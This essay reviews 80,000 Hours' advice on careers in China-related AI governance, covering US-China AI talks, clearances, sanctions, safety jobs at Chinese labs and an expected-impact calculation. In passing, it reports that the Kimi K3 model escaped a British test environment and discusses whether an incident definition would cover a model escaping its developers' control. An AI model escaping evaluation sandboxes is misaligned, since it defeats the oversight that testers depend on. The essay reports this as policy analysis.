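In 2024, scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the China University of Political Science and Law were circulating drafts of a comprehensive AI law. Many of the people involved took part in dialogues with Western researchers, so the drafts can be used to test Huang's account of how ideas travel. Huang expected a law to pass "at some point", unless the government became afraid of slowing down the industry.

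So far, events have fit the exception better than the forecast. The State Council, China's cabinet, included an AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but dropped it from the plan for 2025. China instead added a short, general provision on AI, effective January 2026, to its cybersecurity law. On 3 November 2026, the national economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. Huang had described this agency as a powerful newcomer to AI policy with an unclear role. His forecast gave no date, so he may still be right.

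The delay shows how little control the scholars have over timing. They could spend years improving a draft, only for the government to set it aside for economic reasons. This doesn't mean the dialogues failed, since ideas from them may have reached standards and guidance, which Chinese agencies can issue much faster than a law.

### Toner's doubts about official talks

Toner was much less hopeful about extending the dialogue from experts to governments. She told 80,000 Hours that the American and Chinese governments were "barely talking at all", partly because officials had not agreed on what AGI is, whether anyone could build it soon, or whether that would be bad. The wider relationship between the two countries also made talks harder. China knew that the US usually wanted talks more than China did, so China could suspend them to show displeasure or ask for something in return.

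When the two governments discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, the United States sent some of its best AI policy people, while China sent specialists on the United States who, in Toner's account, knew almost nothing about AI. She thought the meeting went neither terribly nor well. She suspected that China's motive for such talks might be prestige, since a bilateral meeting on AI makes China look like America's equal.

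American diplomats also remember 2015, when Xi promised Barack Obama that China would stop stealing trade secrets from American companies. Toner said the consensus was that the theft resumed within months, but the record is a little more mixed. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen sharply, although the decline had begun in 2014, before the deal. By 2018 American officials openly accused China of breaking its promise. Either way, an AI agreement that neither side could check would meet the same distrust.

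Her criticism is partly an argument for track two, because unofficial meetings are supposed to provide the missing groundwork. But if China sends diplomats who don't talk to its AI scientists, agreement among the scientists may never influence the official negotiations.

### Official talks in late 2026

The US and Chinese governments now talk more than they did when Toner gave her interview. Donald Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to hold new talks. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former American officials argued the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That insight is a reason for Washington to attend, but seeking it is closer to intelligence gathering than to cooperation, and Chinese officials can read the published argument too.

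US and Chinese economic officials discussed a channel for AI concerns on 20 September, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026). In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry called the AI discussion at those trade talks the first under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. Xi then visited Washington. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the two sides had agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the two sides did not sign a formal AI agreement.

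Running the talks through the trade mechanism gives AI a place on a regular agenda, but it ties AI to tariffs, so a trade dispute could interrupt talks on both. It also puts economic officials in the lead, so the problem Toner saw in Geneva could recur on either side.

The incident channel is still mostly a plan. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that each country should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that as of 17 November, before the next round of talks, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

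Specialists could help with these problems. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) describes a Brookings event in October where experts discussed practical ways of running the dialogue. One basic task is to define an incident. If the Chinese text promises warnings about *anquan* incidents, officials will need to agree on whether that covers a model that escapes its developers' control, a stolen model, a leak of personal data, or all of them.

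## Personal fit, citizenship and the risk of little impact or harm

Few people could help draft such a definition while keeping both governments' trust. 80,000 Hours makes its recommendation conditional on personal fit, and warns that people who take the path will probably achieve little and could do harm.

### Who should consider the path

80,000 Hours looks for people with strong Mandarin and English. It says French or German could also help with coordination between China and the European Union. It also wants "cognitive empathy", the ability to understand how someone else sees a situation without necessarily agreeing. This is hard to maintain among colleagues who lack it for the other country. An analyst in Washington whose office treats every Chinese proposal as a trick will feel pressure to do the same, as will a researcher in Beijing whose colleagues treat American proposals that way.

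Networking ability matters most in policy jobs, but good judgement matters in every job on this path, because people deal with partners who have other agendas, employers who benefit from moving fast, and information that may be dangerous to publish. Judgement is also the hardest trait to check. A language test exposes weak Mandarin within an hour, but people with poor judgement may still feel confident in their own. 80,000 Hours' partial answer is that good judgement includes knowing when to listen to other people.

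In its 2018 guide, 80,000 Hours suggests that people test their interest by studying in China for a month or trying a short project there, and says it may be able to help them find funding. For all-rounders with a deep interest in effective altruism, it suggests grantmaking and operations instead.

In *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC*, Wiblin and Harris (2019) interviewed Toner after she had spent nine months in Beijing and helped to found CSET. She did not love the term "China specialist" because it suggests that knowing about China is a career in itself. She advised people to pick an angle, such as the Chinese economy or military policy, and to study in the country. She described her knowledge of machine learning as "advanced beginner", which was often more than most other people in the room had, and said her knowledge of China helped her in much the same way. AI has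 since become a central subject in Washington, so a beginner probably stands out less now.

### Where citizenship matters

80,000 Hours finds few formal nationality rules outside jobs that need a security clearance. In practice, citizenship matters more the closer a job is to a government.

| Work | Importance of citizenship | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Governance research at Chinese think tanks and universities | High | Most of these institutions have state backing, and some work directly with ministries |
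| American jobs that need a security clearance | Decisive | Only US citizens qualify, and close ties to China can disqualify them too |
| Technical work at Chinese companies and university labs | Moderate | China is trying to recruit foreigners, but they still need good Chinese |
| Coordination research and translation | Low | A mix of nationalities often helps |

No public Chinese rule bars foreigners from handling sensitive government information, but the State Secrets Law exposes them to serious legal risk if they do. 80,000 Hours therefore thinks a foreigner is unlikely to get a job that involves such information. For Chinese citizens, studying abroad for more than six months may rule out some public-sector posts. The review's example is police work, which is far from AI policy, but anyone aiming for a government career should check whether this applies to them before following its advice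 to attend a top graduate school "regardless of location".

Foreign engineers can now enter China more easily. 80,000 Hours originally noted that foreigners generally needed two years of relevant experience for a Chinese work visa, or one year with certain master's degrees. In October 2025, China launched the K-visa, which is meant to give foreign science and technology professionals more flexibility and longer stays. A visa doesn't remove the language barrier in meetings, however, and foreign scientists in China have described fitting into the local culture as tough.

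### Clearances, vetting and sanctions

The review's passage on political barriers has hardly changed since 2022. It still uses Toner's 2019 job title, so keeping the passage in the 2026 revision is little evidence that anyone rechecked its details.

Toner expected her time in China to be a bigger obstacle to getting an American security clearance than her Australian origins. As she understood it, one of the main concerns was "close and ongoing contacts" with Chinese nationals. She hoped that people could live in China to learn and then let those contacts lapse. That might work for an intelligence analyst, but someone who went there to build trust would need to keep the contacts. She suspected that the United States had the balance wrong, since many officials working on China had barely been there, but she noted that she could not see the classified evidence.

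80,000 Hours gives Matthew Pottinger as a counterexample. He reported from Beijing between 1998 and 2005 and became deputy national security adviser in 2019. But he is only one case, and 80,000 Hours expects former foreign journalists to have less trouble than people who worked for organisations tied to the Chinese government. US-China relations have worsened since Toner spoke, so there is little reason to expect clearances to be easier to get now.

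Pressure also comes from the Chinese side. Toner told Wiblin and Harris that people who want to spend a lot of time in China, or work closely with Chinese experts, probably need to censor themselves. She had decided to keep posting about the protests in Hong Kong and the camps in Xinjiang, and accepted that this might hurt her chances of getting a visa. Someone whose plan depends on regular access to Beijing would risk more by making the same choice.

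Since September 2020, Britain has required students from China and some other countries to undergo security vetting if they want to do postgraduate work in AI. The rule, which 80,000 Hours still listed in February 2026, applies to the same people the review encourages to study at leading universities abroad.

The review's account of China's 2021 sanctions is partly out of date. The sanctions targeted European politicians and scholars as well as the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS). China has since lifted those on sitting members of the European Parliament, according to the European Parliament's *China lifts sanctions against MEPs*. Table.Media's *Why the EU remains cautious despite partial lifting of Chinese sanctions* (2025) reports that the restrictions on MERICS were still in place in May 2025. It is discouraging for anyone planning a think tank career that politicians got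 relief before researchers did.

American restrictions on Chinese institutions have grown since 80,000 Hours revised its review. At that time, Z.ai, Huawei, SenseTime and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence faced trade restrictions that could keep former staff from holding a clearance or working on sensitive American projects. In July 2026 the Pentagon added Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University to a separate list of "problematic" foreign institutions. The list now covers 130 institutions, 88 of them in China, according to 任 (2026), *China fordert Ende der US-Sanktionen gegen chinesische Forschungseinrichtungen* ("China demands an end to US sanctions on Chinese research institutions"), published on the state-run site China.org.cn.

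80,000 Hours recommends AI safety groups at both universities but doesn't warn about either, because it revised its review five months before the listing. A researcher at the trade ministry's think tank said the listing would make it harder to maintain long-term partnerships with American institutions. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but American academics with Pentagon funding have reason to be careful about co-authors at a listed university.

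Rules can also discourage work that they do not forbid. Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, spent two weeks in China and argues in the September 2026 episode *Nathan Goes to China #3* that export controls on chips have deterred joint research on AI safety. He suggests that the US government state that the controls are not meant to interfere with such research. He does not name the people he met, so listeners cannot tell how common the problem is.

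### Safety jobs inside Chinese institutions

Someone who gets a safety job at a Chinese company could research ways to make its models safer, spread good practice among colleagues and, once senior, help shape industry standards. 80,000 Hours advises joining only a company whose leaders already care about the risks, because employees would find it hard to change their minds. The policy jobs it describes include posts at the research institutes of Tencent and Alibaba, and compliance work that DeepSeek has advertised under titles like "AGI Legal Counsel". 80,000 Hours adds that companies sometimes take safety seriously only after a high-profile incident, so an employee may have to wait years for colleagues to listen.

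The employee also helps the company. An engineer who makes a model more reliable also makes it more useful, which may speed up the race. A policy adviser can make the company seem more cautious than it is, and 80,000 Hours warns that some roles may seem good for the world but mostly help the company succeed. It says most of the companies on its list have tested how well their models withstand deliberate attacks. Companies have commercial reasons to run such tests anyway, so 80,000 Hours' advice that applicants ask current staff how the company treats its public commitments is sensible.

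#### Moonshot's limits on hacking

An October 2026 release by Moonshot shows both sides of the argument. The company removed cyberattack-related data from its new model's training but kept the general coding skills of the model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It planned to publish the model's weights, the files that let anyone run and modify it, and said it did not want them to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

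Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model solved 81%, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. The released model therefore kept about five-sixths of the improvement in hacking that the uncut version made. One likely reason is that skill at hacking overlaps heavily with skill at programming. Another is that the new model is K3 with much more training, as Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains, so the filter probably didn't remove what K3 had already learned.

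The cut still made a difference. DeepSeek's rival open model scored 85.7% on the same test, so without the filter, Moonshot's model would have been the better of the two at hacking. But nobody can recall open weights after release, and a skilled user could train the missing abilities back in.

It is hard to say how much credit safety-minded staff deserve. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) had already examined the previous model's hacking skills. K3 had also escaped a British test environment in August, and a week before the October release China proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware. Any of these could have persuaded Moonshot's managers. Still, the case shows that a leading Chinese company will accept a weaker score to limit misuse, which makes a job inside such a company look more promising than it did when 80,000 Hours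 revised its review.

The same release also intensified competition. Moonshot reported that K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a coding test, by 65.7% to 58.2%. A safety researcher who joined the company would be associated with that result and with the company's political troubles. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the American science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model and of having access to restricted Nvidia chips. 80,000 Hours did not name Moonshot among the companies facing trade restrictions, but an employee who later wanted to work in Washington might still have to explain having worked there.

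#### University labs and think tanks

University labs avoid some of these problems. A senior academic can start a safety project at any well-funded lab, while a student needs a group that already works on safety. Academics can also influence companies without joining them. Researchers at Peking University, for example, have worked with Alibaba on alignment.

Chinese think tanks offer the most direct route to officials, because nearly all of them are affiliated with the government. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, leads Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, whose members are mostly retired officials. 80,000 Hours says the best candidates for influential posts have a technical degree from a top Chinese university, preferably followed by a postgraduate degree in public policy.

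Advisers this close to a ministry do not control how it uses their work. A method for tracing AI-generated text could help the police catch fraudsters, but it could also help censors find critics. 80,000 Hours originally wrote that ethical judgement may be especially important in these jobs. It dropped that sentence from the revision, although the point still applies.

### Other ways to do harm

80,000 Hours warns that acting alone is a particularly easy way to do harm. Suppose ten people each consider leaking a confidential Chinese proposal to the press, and each independently has a 10% chance of mistakenly thinking it wise. The chance that at least one leaks it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. One leak does the damage even if the other nine hold back, and Chinese participants may then distrust all ten. 80,000 Hours therefore advises people to consult a good network and avoid unilateral action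 "even when you think it is justified". This advice works less well if everyone in the network shares a blind spot, which is a danger in a small field.

80,000 Hours says that people who work on neglected problems can accidentally do more damage. Because the field is small, an extra person is more valuable, but there are also fewer colleagues to notice or repair mistakes.

People in these jobs could also spread hazardous information. A translator might find a little-known paper that explains how to remove a model's safeguards, and an English translation would help attackers as well as defenders. Openness can also intensify the AI race by showing each side how close the other is. Translation and joint research depend on sharing information, so people doing this work can't avoid these risks by withholding everything. 80,000 Hours asks them to weigh the risks and benefits of disclosure impartially,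 but gives no rule for how to do it.

A successful agreement can do harm too. 80,000 Hours asks its readers what harmful uses of AI might follow if they made a useful compromise easier to reach. Toner gave Wiblin and Harris an example. She had taken part in a workshop behind a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI. The organisers wanted something that everyone could support, and their definition of "malicious" left out state surveillance. A year later, after seeing how China used AI against Muslims in Xinjiang, she thought surveillance would be much harder to exclude. Negotiators on AI safety face the same choice, because Beijing is more likely to sign an agreement that ignores surveillance, but such an agreement could make China's surveillance look more acceptable.

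80,000 Hours also suggests asking whether the same or worse would happen without you. The question is reasonable, but people can use it to excuse almost anything, such as building a surveillance system that someone else would have built anyway. It applies equally to the good a person hopes to do, since someone else might also have arranged the dialogue.

### The case against mass outreach in China

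The 2018 guide is similarly cautious about promoting effective altruism in China. 80,000 Hours opposed mass outreach there partly because first messages are hard to take back. It had learned this from its own experience, as many people still thought 80,000 Hours was mainly about "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job in order to donate) long after it had said this was usually not the best option.

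Translation made a bad first impression more likely. The initial Chinese name for effective altruism, 有效利他主义, used a word for altruism that implied great self-sacrifice. The name also sounded foreign and resembled that of a political ideology, which the government might dislike. One possible translation of "existential risk", 生存危机, was very close to 生化危机, the Chinese title of the video game *Resident Evil*. The guide suggested that Chinese writers might do better to quote Mozi, a philosopher who argued for universal concern around 400 BCE, than the Australian philosopher Peter Singer.

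The political risk was worse. The Chinese government is wary of non-governmental groups that seek change from below, and the guide calls being blacklisted a "nearly irreversible setback". The guide's caution has proved sound for AI safety, as Chinese scientists have since explained the subject to Chinese audiences themselves.

The guide says Chinese citizens on this path should ideally already be heavily involved in effective altruism in the West, which fits badly with the rest of its advice. Those ties would help them advise Western organisations, but could count against them at the state-linked think tanks where their citizenship is most useful.

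### The chance of a large impact

Even someone who avoids all these mistakes may change nothing. 80,000 Hours lists four conditions for a very large impact:

1. The person is in a position to influence key decisions about AI when someone has to make them.
2. They have the judgement and expertise to push those decisions in a good direction.
3. AI turns out to have major potential downsides or upsides.
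4. Coordination problems are solvable but would not solve themselves.

80,000 Hours considers it "somewhat unlikely" that all four conditions will hold, and concludes that the median outcome for someone on this path is "to have little impact". On the second condition, it says that a smart, motivated person would plausibly have struggled to make the Industrial Revolution go better or worse in the long run. The list of conditions has not changed since 2022, but rapid progress in AI has made the third more likely to hold. It has also made the first harder to meet for anyone who still needs years to learn Chinese and build a network.

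80,000 Hours gives no probabilities, so the following numbers are only an illustration. If each condition has a 50% chance and they are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. About 15 people in 16 would then have little impact, but the path could still be worthwhile if the sixteenth did enough good. Harm changes the calculation:

expected impact = (6.25% × size of the benefit) − (chance of harm × size of the harm)

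If the harm is as large as the benefit, the expected impact turns negative once the chance of harm exceeds 6.25%. If it is twice as large, the threshold falls to about 3.1%.

The conditions are unlikely to be independent, and harm depends on some of them too. A person who has no influence, or who works in a world where AI matters little, can't do much damage. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the person has influence and the stakes are high. If they have good judgement in half of those cases, and coordination is solvable in half of the cases with good judgement, the chance of success is the same 6.25%. In the cases with poor judgement, which are 12.5% of the total, the person might do as much harm as success would do good. The expected impact is then negative only if poor judgement leads to such harm more than half the time.

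Better judgement improves the odds quickly. If the chance of good judgement rises to 80%, the chance of success is 10% and the chance of serious harm is at most 5%, even if every misjudgement is disastrous. If the chance of good judgement falls to 30%, the chance of success drops to 3.75%, and the expected impact becomes negative once about a fifth of misjudgements cause serious harm. This supports 80,000 Hours' emphasis on judgement and suggests that the path could be good for one person and harmful for another with the same language skills.

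Expected impact includes bad outcomes as well as good ones, but the review's expected-impact argument does not subtract possible harm. 80,000 Hours recommends the path because the impact "could be very large indeed" if all four conditions hold, and because of the backup options. It discusses harm only afterwards. It may have allowed for harm informally when it chose the cautious rating "sometimes recommended", and its advice to consult others should make harm less likely. But it never estimates how likely or how large the harm might be, so readers cannot tell whether the expected impact is still positive for someone like them. The backup options do not solve this problem, because they protect the person's career and not the people a mistake would hurt.
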